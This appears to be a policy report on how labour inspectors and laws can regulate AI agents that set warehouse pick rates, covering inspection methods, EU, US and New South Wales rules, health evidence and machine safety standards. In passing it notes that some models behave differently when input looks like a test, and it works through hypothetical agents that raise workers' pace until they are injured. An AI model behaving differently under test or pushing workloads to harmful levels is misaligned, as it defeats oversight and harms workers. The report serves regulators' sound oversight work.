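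According to *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, the inspectors gave three weeks' notice, worked through a checklist at the services' offices and did not visit the homes where staff provided care. Afterwards they reported breaches and what the services had to do to avoid a fine. Managers in the inspection group more often reported that they had taken or planned measures, according to *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk*. Either the measures were too weak or a year was too short for staff to notice them. An inspector who asks only whether a warehouse has a policy on workload could get the same result.

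### Choosing where to inspect, and telling other firms

OSHA has tended to choose which workplaces to inspect by their past injury rates. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson, Levine and Toffel trained models to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did with the same number of inspections. Inspecting the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have done almost as well, and an agency could explain that choice more easily. They acknowledge concerns about the transparency and fairness of such predictions.

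Neither method would find a warehouse that installed an agent last month, unless the inspectorate knew about the installation. A firm's past injuries reflect how it used to work. A short notification, such as a form on which firms report that an agent sets pick rates or dispatches vehicles, would provide information about the new agent for use in the prediction.

Publicising an inspection can improve compliance at firms that no inspector visits. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about inspections that led to fines above roughly $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares the neighbours of facilities fined just above this cutoff with the neighbours of those fined just below it. *One press release OSHA violations yields compliance equal 210 inspections*, from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, reports that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at facilities in the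 same industry within five kilometres, with smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement.

Johnson finds signs that employers improved because they feared costly reactions from workers. The American Economic Association cautions that the decline of unions and local newspapers may have weakened this effect. When an agent causes the problem, the firms using the same product most need the warning, and they may be hundreds of kilometres away. A press release would need to name the product, the version and the setting that caused the problem.

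Schubert and colleagues cite American research in which inspecting one site did not necessarily make the company's other sites safer, and in which firms caught in one state later committed fewer violations there but more elsewhere. A chain that configures its agent centrally could correct the settings for 40 warehouses in an afternoon, or only for the one the inspector visited.

### How many inspectors there are

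The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, uses a benchmark of one inspector per 10,000 workers in industrial market economies. The benchmark is only a rough guide for safety, because labour inspectors in many countries also check wages and hours. According to a 2006 paper for the ILO's governing body, many countries had given inspectorates more work without enough extra qualified staff.

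| Inspectorate | Inspectors | Workers per inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, federal OSHA, 2026 report | 5.0 per million workers | 200,000 |
| United States, federal and state, earlier count | 1,875 | 80,014 |
| Great Britain, HSE, October 2025 | 899 | about 37,000 |
| Germany, state inspectorates, 2023 | 2,257 | about 19,000 |
| Germany, state and accident insurers, 2023 | 4,417 | about 9,500 |

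The US federal figure comes from the union federation AFL-CIO, as quoted in Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*, and the combined US figure comes from ASSP's *10 facts about the state of workplace safety in the US*. The British count comes from *Health and Safety Executive*, a minister's written answer (Timms, 2025), and the German counts come from Schubert and colleagues. The German ratio is based on about 42 million employees, and the British ratio on about 33 million people in work. The British ratio leaves out council inspectors, who cover most warehouses, but includes HSE's trainees and managers.

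Germany meets the benchmark only if the insurers' inspectors are counted. The state inspectorates spend an estimated 40% of their capacity on other matters, such as emissions and product safety, and their visits fell from 624,014 in 1991 to 133,564 in 2023. A federal law of December 2020 requires each state to inspect at least 5% of its workplaces a year from 2026.

The AFL-CIO calculates that OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace once. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) also reports that OSHA had 736 inspectors in June 2025, down from 846 in February of the previous year. OSHA visits dangerous workplaces more often than average, but no inspectorate could review every update to every AI agent.

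### Inspecting the warehouse's scheduling agent

In a hypothetical case, an inspector visits the 200-person warehouse in May 2026, two months after its scheduling agent raised the pick rate and two pickers injured their backs. She first orders the firm to preserve its records and to ask the vendor to keep the March version of the agent available. The law on preserving accident scenes was written for machines and buildings, so a court might have to decide whether it covers a model on a vendor's servers.

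**Permissions.** The inspector checks what the agent's account can do in the warehouse system. The agent can set any pick rate up to 200 items an hour. Once the firm has lowered the limit to 110, she can have someone enter 150 through the same account on a test copy, to see whether the system refuses. This is probably the most dependable step, because a limit outside the model applies whatever the model produces, even after an update. But this check doesn't show how the agent behaves below the limit. Two permitted actions may also be dangerous together, such as setting a faster pace and sending more trucks into the same aisles. And the agent might message a supervisor who has the permission it lacks and approves whatever it proposes.

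**Instructions.** The firm's standing instructions to the agent are to ship all orders by six o'clock and keep overtime low. They do not mention strain or rest. In a message from early March, a manager added that late orders are "not acceptable". These texts are good evidence of what the employer asked for, which matters if the case goes to court, but poor evidence of what the agent does, since a model may not follow an instruction every time. The vendor may also have added instructions that the warehouse cannot see.

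**Action logs.** A good log records each command the agent gave, the time and the data the agent had just read. For example, it would show that on 12 March the agent raised the afternoon target from 100 to 130, eleven minutes after a supplier reported a late delivery. The log cannot show whether people worked at that pace, so the inspector compares it with records that the agent does not write, such as data from the pickers' scanners. If the scanners displayed targets that are missing from the log, the log is incomplete. She should be wary of any explanation the agent wrote for its decision, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its output.

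**Version history.** The vendor updated the model on 3 March. Two injuries are far too few to show that the new version is more dangerous, but the agent changes targets several times a day, which gives the inspector enough changes to compare. If it set targets above 120 twice in February and nineteen times in March, something changed, but it could have been the number of orders rather than the model. The inspector can check this by comparing days with similar order volumes. She also needs the vendor to confirm that it made no other changes, since a vendor can change the model without renaming the product.

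The employer's risk assessment dates from 2024 and covers racks, forklifts and lifting, but not the agent. That omission is probably a breach in Britain or the European Union, and the inspector can find it without knowing anything about AI. A thorough assessment would be weaker evidence of compliance than a missing one is of a breach, because the measures it describes may never have been carried out. DGUV Forum warns of such paperwork and recommends talking to people at their workstations to check.

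**Replay.** The inspector asks for a rerun of the decision of 12 March, with the same version, instructions and data, on a copy that cannot alter the real rota. The output may differ, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with that randomness turned off, small differences in how servers process requests can change the result. A single rerun therefore shows very little. Many reruns show how often the agent makes the dangerous choice in that situation. If the chance of it is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is

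(1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, twenty runs would all look safe 82% of the time. The inspector needs about 300 clean runs to rule out a 1% chance with 95% confidence. If the agent faces such a decision twice a day, even a 1% chance means about seven dangerous choices a year. She can also change one input at a time. If the target stays at 100 when she removes the supplier's message, the late delivery probably triggered the increase.

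An inspector's results apply only to the version and situations she tested, and some models behave differently when their input looks like a test. If the vendor has retired the March version, she cannot replay the decision, and rerunning it on the May version does not reliably show how the March version behaved.

In interviews, pickers can tell the inspector what they do to reach their target of 130, which may include skipping breaks or cutting across the truck lane. Software records won't show this unless someone thought to collect it. She should speak to pickers in private and include temporary staff, who have the most to fear from complaining. Workers often won't know whether an agent or a manager set their target, but the log can help establish that. A few interviews also can't show how common a shortcut is, though the trucks' sensors might.

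The inspector may finish the visit unable to prove that the agent caused either back injury, but she doesn't need that proof to act. She can order the firm to assess the risk and to enforce a maximum pick rate in the warehouse system, where the agent can't change it. Banning the agent outright could create a new hazard if nobody on site still knows how to plan a shift, so a stop order should require a workable fallback.

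### What inspectorates have done about AI

Guidance has mostly applied existing duties to AI. In 2024 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) said that employers should assess the risk of any use of AI that affects health and safety, including cyber security threats. In Australia, the New South Wales regulator's research centre backed a scorecard in 2021 that helps firms look for safety hazards when they introduce AI. A 2026 law in the same state goes further by giving union officials some access to the software. In the US, the Biden administration's Department of Labor published voluntary principles on AI and workers' well-being in October 2024.

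The best-known enforcement cases concern the pace of work and monitoring software at Amazon, not AI agents. Washington State's combined insurer and inspectorate cited several Amazon warehouses in 2021 and 2022. It linked back and shoulder injuries to the pace of work and, at one site, to the system that monitored and disciplined staff. One citation carried a $60,000 fine. Amazon appealed, and in 2024 an appeals judge found that the state had not proved its case. Federal OSHA settled its own ergonomics cases against Amazon in December 2024. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and committed to ergonomic measures across its sites.

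California had an easier case than Washington. State law requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and in 2024 the Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to do so at two warehouses. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas and appealed. California had to show that workers had not received a document, whereas Washington had to show that a particular pace injures people. An inspectorate with few software specialists will find a disclosure duty like California's much easier to enforce.

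In the European Union, data protection authorities have imposed some of the largest fines over software that manages workers. The French authority fined Amazon's warehouse company €32 million in December 2023, and Amazon challenged the fine in court. The authority's objections included indicators that flagged scanners left idle for ten minutes and items scanned too soon after one another. The legal issue was privacy, but an indicator that penalises short pauses is also a safety concern. Labour inspectorates could learn a good deal from the data protection authorities' case files.

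### Skills, trade secrets and foreign servers

Few inspectors can read an agent's configuration or design a replay, and people with those skills earn far more in industry. But a generalist can check the risk assessment, the pick-rate limit and what workers report, and a small national team could handle logs and replays for the whole country.

Inspectorates could also use independent technical assessors. Britain would need little or no new law for this, because HSE's *LAE1 blank proforma*, the form on which councils report their enforcement work, includes contractors and agency staff among the officers who may hold inspectors' powers. Another model is the European Union's directive on platform work, which lets workers' representatives call in an expert on automated systems, at the platform's expense if the platform is large. An assessor whom the warehouse chose and paid would have a reason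 to please it, so the inspectorate could choose the assessor and bill the firm, much as HSE already charges firms for the time it spends on serious breaches.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for vendors to refuse an inspector access to their instructions and models. Convention 81, one of the labour inspection standards that the ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspections* (2023) treat as an international benchmark, forbids inspectors to reveal commercial secrets, even after they leave the job. Secrecy is a better argument against publishing the material or giving it to a competitor's consultant. The inspector also rarely needs the most valuable secret, the model's internal parameters, because she could learn almost nothing about pick rates from them.

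Agents hosted abroad are harder to inspect, since an inspector in Hamburg cannot enter a data centre in Oregon. Authorities can help one another, as when Italy's data protection authority worked with its Spanish counterpart on Glovo, a delivery company whose Italian riders got their shifts through software run by the Spanish parent. The Italian authority fined the Italian subsidiary €2.6 million in 2021. Such cooperation is slow, and it is quicker to go through the employer, who is within the inspector's jurisdiction. The inspector can order the warehouse to produce the logs and, if the vendor won't supply them, to stop letting the agent set the pace of work. A firm that expects such an order has good reason to secure access to the logs before signing the vendor's contract.

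## Employers' safety duties when software directs people's work

An inspector who finds that an AI agent has sped up work in a warehouse can act only if the employer has broken a legal duty. Safety laws rarely set a maximum pace of work, so most cases depend on the employer's general duty to protect workers, which legislators wrote into law long before AI agents existed.

### General duties of care

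The European Union's Framework Directive of 1989 (89/391) makes employers responsible for safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". This duty covers a rota whether a human planner or an agent writes it. Article 6 also requires employers to adapt work to the individual, in particular to alleviate monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". The drafters probably had assembly lines in mind, but the wording also fits a pick rate set by an agent. Employers must also consult workers when planning new technology, and adjust their safety measures as circumstances change.

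The directive gives no figure for an acceptable pace, and member states have some freedom in how strictly they apply the duty. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice let Britain, then a member, keep a law that requires employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since 2013, German law has expressly required employers to include psychological strain in their risk assessments.

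The American duty is narrower. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act applies where OSHA has no specific standard, and OSHA has none on the pace of work. Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics standard in 2001. To win a case under the clause, OSHA has to prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that a feasible measure would have reduced it. The physical harm requirement mostly excludes exhaustion and anxiety.

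Feasibility has been hard to prove in cases about pace. In a 1997 ruling on the baker Pepperidge Farm, the federal commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations accepted that the clause can cover ergonomic hazards. It upheld citations over heavy lifting but rejected those over fast repetitive work, because the government had not proved that further measures were feasible. Feasibility might be easier to prove when an agent sets the pace, because the firm can lower a pick rate by changing one number, although it could still argue that the lost output makes the change too expensive.

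Every Australian state and territory except Victoria has enacted a version of a model law that covers psychological as well as physical health. It requires businesses to eliminate risks, or to minimise them as far as is reasonably practicable. Safe Work Australia (2026), the national body that maintains the model law, says this includes identifying how AI could affect health and safety. Businesses must also consult workers before introducing technology that may affect them. Safe Work Australia also says that designers of AI must make their products safe and tell business customers about the hazards they have identified.

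All three duties cover an agent that allocates work, at least where it threatens physical injury, but proving a breach is harder. In Europe and Australia, exposing people to a risk can be a breach even if nobody is injured, but the authorities still have to show that a particular pace of work is risky and that the employer could reasonably have reduced the risk. *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* (Pekarek and Healy, 2026) points out that a worker who suspects an algorithm of causing an unsafe workload will struggle to prove it without access to the system. New South Wales has passed a law that addresses this problem.

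### The New South Wales Act

The idea for New South Wales's digital work system duty dates from 2022, when a parliamentary committee recommended regulating how software allocates work. Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*, a law firm's history of the Act, records that the Greens proposed a duty in June 2025 but failed to get it passed. In August the Labor government included its own version in a workers' compensation bill. Most of that bill dealt with psychological injury claims, according to Hamilton Locke's *NSW Government proposes new Digital Work System Duty to the WHS Act*. Parliament removed the duty from the bill, and the government reintroduced it in November as a separate bill, which passed on 12 February 2026.

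*Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses* (Cueto, 2026) describes new laws in New South Wales that strengthen enforcement on psychosocial hazards but narrow access to compensation. If fewer psychological injuries lead to paid claims, premiums give employers less reason to prevent those injuries, so prevention depends more on inspectors and safety duties.

The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". An earlier version also listed software, but the government dropped the word to meet concerns that the definition would cover email, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The definition is still very broad. A spreadsheet that assigns shifts by seniority follows an algorithm, and the definition plainly includes AI agents.

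Two provisions create duties for employers. An addition to section 19, the existing primary duty of care, makes clear that a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The new section 21A deals specifically with the allocation of work. As NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025) shows, it has two parts. The first repeats the duty for work allocated "by" a digital work system. The second requires the business to consider whether allocating work "by or using" such a system creates any of these risks:

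- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discriminatory practices or decisions

If the warehouse's agent drafts the rota and a supervisor approves it every morning, the firm could argue that the supervisor allocates the work, but because of the words "or using", it would still have to consider the four risks.

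The duty to consider these risks may be the most enforceable part of section 21A. The Act does not define "excessive" or "unreasonable", and experts could disagree about whether 130 items an hour is too many. Proving whether a firm considered the question is easier, as is proving whether it disclosed quotas under California's rule. However, a firm can record that it considered a risk and change nothing. It would then have to defend that decision under the first part of the section, where the maximum fine for a business, for the gravest breaches, is about A$11.2 million.

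The most disputed provision concerns union officials who hold a safety entry permit. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* confirms that they could already enter a workplace over a suspected breach and inspect any relevant system, including a digital one. Under the new power, they can require the business to give them "reasonable assistance" with the inspection. According to HWL Ebsworth, another law firm, the government told parliament that this could mean giving access to the system or explaining how it works, so that the official can identify its risks. A company that refuses without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to A$66,770. It does not have to help if that would break another law, such as a privacy statute.

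This assistance is very useful when the system is an AI agent, because an official looking at its control screen may see only that day's targets.

### Changes in parliament, and when the Act starts

The lower house of the NSW Parliament added "unlawful" before "discriminatory" in the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026). Without that change, a firm might have had to justify any distinction between workers, including sensible ones such as giving lighter tasks to someone with a bad back.

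Later changes restricted the union power. According to Ashurst's *Australia's first specific safety laws*, a union official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, follow guidelines from the state inspectorate, SafeWork NSW, and wait until at least a month after the first guidelines appear before using the power. The inspectorate must consult the public before it issues the guidelines. Swaab's *Michael Byrnes is quoted in the article* (2026) quotes Bran Black of the Business Council of Australia, who said the bill should never have passed but called these conditions "hard-fought guardrails".

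Two days' notice gives an employer enough time to lower a pick rate before the official arrives, so she would need the log of past targets more than a view of the current settings. The guidelines will be much more useful if they say that assistance includes providing the log.

The main duties do not appear to have started as of late 2026. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* explains that only the provisions for developing the guidelines took effect when the Act received assent on 18 February. The law firm Holding Redlich reads the Act as allowing the government to start the employers' duties before the guidelines exist. But SafeWork NSW has announced that the remaining provisions will start together, at least one month after it publishes the guidelines. It planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, then a public consultation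 of four to six weeks.

That timetable runs close to the state election in March 2027. The opposition Coalition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win, which could happen before anyone has used the Act. The Act also requires the minister to review the provisions if the national model law comes to address the same matters, which has become more likely. A national review published in October 2026 called for an AI strategy covering work allocation, work intensity and surveillance, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, a statement from the ACTU, the Australian union federation.

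In the meantime, employers have national guidance, which Safe Work Australia released on 23 July 2026, according to Thomsons' *AI at work*. The guidance asks businesses to manage AI risks as they would any other risk. Safe Work Australia lists a pace of work set by computers as a source of risk, and suggests designing automated systems so that workers can alter the pace, change tasks or pause. Businesses should review their controls before a software update that is likely to bring new risks. Safe Work Australia includes updates that providers push to their customers, although a firm can review its controls beforehand only if the vendor announces the update.

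### Whether the general duty was enough

Both sides largely agree that the old duty already covered digital systems. The state treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, told parliament that the bill was meant to put their coverage "beyond doubt", which suggests that he thought they were already covered. Mallesons reports that many commentators found the new duty unnecessary because they thought the old one already applied.

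The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, which represents safety professionals, called the NSW digital safety bill "fundamentally flawed" in *Calls for NSW Government to rethink new digital safety laws for workplaces* (2026), because it treated technology as a separate hazard when the root cause was poor work design. The institute's chair, Celia Antonovsky, argued that fatigue is the same whether a person or a machine assigned the task. Business groups objected more to the inspections. Business NSW's *Heavy‑handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026) warned of union access to scheduling software and company emails, and Australian Industry Group's *Statement on proposed new NSW WHS duties and rights* had opposed the 2025 version as heavy-handed at a time of low productivity growth.

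Supporters reply that a duty does little good if nobody can check it. Mark Morey of Unions NSW, quoted in OHS Reps' *NSW passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, said firms that use the tools responsibly have nothing to fear. Pekarek and Healy see the Act as moving the burden back to businesses, which must make sure their systems are safe rather than leave workers to show that the systems are dangerous.

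The critics are right that the general duty already covered an agent, and Antonovsky is right about fatigue. But a supervisor who wants 60 people to work faster has to walk round and tell them, and he hears their complaints as he does. An agent can raise every target in a second, and it receives no complaints unless someone has arranged for it to. That difference justifies some rules about access and records, even if the underlying duty stays the same. The case for a separate category of hazard is weaker, because a human manager who set the same pace would do the same harm.

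German workers have a stronger right than the one that caused this dispute. If employees have elected a works council to represent them, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor performance or behaviour. Since 2021 the council has also been able to call in an AI expert at the employer's expense. A German council can negotiate a limit on the pick rate before the agent starts, whereas an official in New South Wales has to suspect a breach first. However, many smaller German firms have no works council.

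### Newer rules in the European Union

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 contains the most specific safety duty. Under Article 12, as Hamilton Locke summarises it, platforms must evaluate the risks that automated monitoring and decision-making pose to their workers, including accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic risks. They must then check that their safeguards are suitable and introduce preventive measures. The article also forbids platforms from using these systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers, which is closer to a rule on work pace than anything in the New South Wales Act.

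The directive applies to digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps, and its safety article protects only platform workers who count as employees. It doesn't cover a warehouse with 200 ordinary staff, even if the warehouse's agent works much like a delivery app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, its platforms don't yet have these duties, because a directive binds governments, not private firms.

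The AI Act covers ordinary employers, but its main employment rules do not apply yet. It classes some workplace AI as high-risk, including systems for hiring, for monitoring and evaluating workers, and for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A firm that uses such a system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. It will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using the system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

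An agent that sets one pace for the whole shift based on the number of orders might fall outside the high-risk category, because it is not allocating tasks by individual behaviour. If it also compares pickers with one another or flags the slow ones, it is evaluating performance and falls under the rules. But the uniform pace could hurt more people, so the legal category is a poor guide to physical risk.

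In December 2025 the European Parliament voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. The Commission does not have to follow the request. Earlier that month, the Commission had begun consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, and the consultation covered algorithmic management among other topics. As of late 2026, no EU law on algorithmic management covers workplaces in general.

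### American state laws and vetoes

American states have done more to regulate quotas than AI. California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It requires written notice of quotas and forbids any that would prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws. Minnesota's also requires the state to investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the average for its industry. These laws treat quotas the same whether a person or an agent set them, so they are simpler to apply than a law that has to define AI.

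In June 2025, New York added a duty for large warehouse employers to prevent injuries by assessing jobs for risks of strain, including a rapid pace, and reducing those risks. This is the nearest American equivalent of the European risk assessment, though it covers only one industry.

Governors in two states vetoed broader AI bills in 2025. In October, Gavin Newsom vetoed California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and forbidden them to rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. He objected that the notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools. The bill would have done more for a picker dismissed for missing her target than for one injured while meeting it. Virginia's governor had vetoed a wider bill on high-risk AI in March. An Illinois law on AI in employment decisions took effect in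 January 2026, but it covers discrimination, not the pace of work.

### What is known about health effects

Much of the best evidence comes from studies, done before firms used agents, of working conditions that an agent could create. One such condition is job strain, the combination of high demands and little control over one's work. In 2012 Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled 13 European cohort studies with 197,473 participants and found that people with job strain had a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease than people without it. In 2017 Ida Madsen and colleagues reported that job strain was associated with a 77% higher risk of depression in published studies, but only a 27% higher risk in previously unpublished data. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because journals tend to publish striking results. These studies compare people in different jobs, so other differences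 between those people may explain part of the extra risk.

Electronic monitoring has small average effects. In 2023, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people and found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance (the correlation was −0.01), which weakens the usual business case for it. Workers viewed monitoring more favorably when it was transparent and less invasive.

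Research on Amazon's warehouses comes closest to the example in this report. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and colleagues used federal injury records to compare sites where robots bring shelves to the pickers with traditional sites. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. Workers' posts in an online forum suggested that the robotic sites had higher quotas and more repetitive movements. AI agents could plausibly produce the same pattern, since a system can remove the most dangerous tasks and speed up the rest. A 2023 survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers by Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto found that 41% had been injured at work there and that 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. The survey had no comparison group, so its results don't establish how much of this was due to the pace of work.

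Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella found more reassuring results in a German household survey that followed workers from 2000 to 2020. Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI, they found no sizeable harm to mental health or well-being, and some signs of better physical health among workers without a university degree. When the researchers used workers' own reports of AI use instead, they found slightly lower job and life satisfaction. The data end before ChatGPT appeared, and most of the AI they cover did not direct anyone's work.

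In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, published in 2025, 27% thought their firms' algorithmic management tools did not adequately protect workers' health. The evidence as a whole supports concern about agents that increase demands on workers and reduce their control, but gives much less reason to worry about AI at work in general. An agent that let pickers slow down when they needed to might well be better for them than a strict supervisor.

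### An agent that raises the pace a little every week

Suppose the warehouse's agent keeps to every legal limit on every shift. Breaks come on time, everyone gets eleven hours' rest between shifts, and no item weighs more than two kilograms. But each week the agent treats the pace that pickers have just achieved as normal and asks for 0.5% more. Starting from 100 items an hour, the rate after w weeks is

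100 × 1.005^w

After a year the target is about 130 items an hour, up from 100. In seven hours of picking, a person who used to lift 700 items now lifts about 910, which is an extra 420 kilograms if each item weighs two kilograms. This can happen without any manager choosing it. Pickers who can't keep up leave, so the average pace of those who remain rises, and the agent's data then seem to confirm that the new target is achievable.

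Limits on individual lifts would not stop the target from rising. The lifting formula of NIOSH, the American research institute for occupational safety, would allow about 14 kilograms per lift at this frequency in ideal conditions. OSHA would have to show that the pace itself was a recognised hazard likely to cause serious physical harm, and Washington State failed with a similar case against Amazon. California's quota law would require the firm to disclose the target, but not to justify it. Workers there can ask for their own speed data for the last 90 days, but the target would have risen by only 7% in that time.

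New York's quota law might incidentally slow the agent's quota changes. Employers must give workers an updated description of a quota within two business days of changing it, so the firm would have to send a new notice every week. After a few months, the pickers would have a written record of how their quota had changed.

The AI Act's log rule would not guarantee a full record even after December 2027. If the firm kept its logs for only the required six months, they would show a rise of 14%, less than half of the full year's rise. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems on workers at least every two years. After two years, an agent on this path would require 68% more of workers than at the start, if they could still keep up.

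In New South Wales, section 21A would require the firm to consider whether the workload was excessive, but it does not specify how often. The firm could consider this once, when the rate was 100, and claim to have done its duty. The national guidance calls for a review before a software update, but the agent has worked the same way since the first day, with no update. The guidance also provides for a review when the workers' elected safety representative reasonably believes that the controls have stopped working. This trigger is more promising because the pickers will feel the change before anyone measures it.

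The Framework Directive probably gives inspectors the strongest case. If the risk assessment describes picking at 100 items an hour and people now pick 130, the employer has not adjusted its measures to changing circumstances, and an inspector can show this from two documents. She needs to compare the current pace with the pace in the assessment, because the change since last week would always look harmless.

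The employer could still reasonably argue that the higher rate has not increased strain. If the firm has moved its most popular goods next to the packing tables, a picker may walk half as far and find 130 items an hour easier than 100 used to be. Strain depends on reach, weight, walking and rest as well as the number of items picked per hour. The inspector would have to watch how people now do the work and ask them how they feel at the end of a shift. The employer would have to explain why nobody had done this in the past year.

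## Safety rules for AI agents that control machines

Engineers who build driverless trucks have a numerical safety target to meet, whereas nobody can say exactly which pick rate is too high. The engineers' field, functional safety, deals with protective functions, such as a scanner that stops a truck when someone steps in front of it. If the truck keeps moving, the function has failed dangerously. Because every part eventually breaks, engineers aim to keep such failures below a stated rate per hour.

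### Performance levels

Most machine builders work with the standard ISO 13849-1, which has five performance levels.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
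| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The builder chooses a level based on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people come near it and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires systems that detect people to meet level d, or less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The more general standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as level d.

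Builders usually calculate these figures. Suppose a stop function has two channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and the controller checks both every 24 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same day about 2.4 times in a billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 24). Some causes, such as overheating, disable both channels at once. If these cause 2% of failures, the rate rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which still meets level d.

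The calculation works because engineers know how often relays and sensors break and can make the channels different enough to fail separately. Two copies of one neural network would give little protection, because they would usually fail to detect the same person at the same moment.

### Three million hours without a failure

A builder who can't calculate the rate from the parts could try to prove it by testing the whole function. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

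e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours, the test must be long enough that a function with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time. That gives

T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours

One truck running day and night would need 342 years to complete the test, and a hundred trucks would need almost three and a half years. If the function fails once, the required operating time rises to about 4.7 million hours.

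The result also applies only to the version the builder tested. If the vendor replaces the model every month, about 4,100 trucks would have to run around the clock to finish the test before the next update. With conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects and keep the rest of the evidence. Retraining a neural network can slightly change all of its behaviour, so it is hard to argue that the earlier test hours still count as evidence. A more capable model may well make fewer mistakes, but proving it meets the limit takes just as long.

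Even three million hours of testing can give a misleading failure rate, because an AI system's mistakes don't occur at a constant rate. A camera system that cannot recognise a person crouching behind a pallet may miss that person every time. Its failure rate depends on how often people crouch there, and a long test in quiet aisles at night would not reveal the problem.

### What the German accident insurers accept

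The insurers' experts do not think AI can currently replace a conventional safety function. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, writes that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe. Tiny changes in conditions can greatly change the output, nobody can test every situation, and it is often unclear how a deep neural network reaches its decisions. The requirements of ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 still apply to AI-based safety systems, but their methods of proof only partly transfer. Svenja Granderath of the BGHM reaches a similar conclusion in DGUV Forum, and adds that assessing the AI model alone is not enough, because a change to a sensor can alter how the whole machine behaves.

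Instead, the insurers propose several weaker kinds of evidence. *Standortbestimmung Künstliche Intelligenz* (Reinert, Schneider and Steimers, 2022) recommends testing a model on situations absent from its training data and counting how often it misses something or raises a false alarm. *Die Sicherheit hängt davon ab, wie künstliche Intelligenz gestaltet ist* (Haase and Steimers, 2021) favours tests during development as well as at the end.

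Error counts help compare models, but a detector that rarely makes errors can still fall far short of a required performance level. If a truck meets people ten times an hour and its detector misses one person in 10,000, it will miss someone once every thousand hours on average. That rate is a thousand times the limit for level d. To meet the limit, the detector could miss at most one person in ten million.

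Beckers therefore recommends using AI in assistance systems, which support the operator but don't count towards the required reduction in risk. One example is a camera that warns a forklift driver about a pedestrian. The insurers' test principles for such systems, GS-BAU-70, allow them only in addition to the protective devices the machine already needs. The systems must also be reliable, make their limits clear to the user and create no new hazards.

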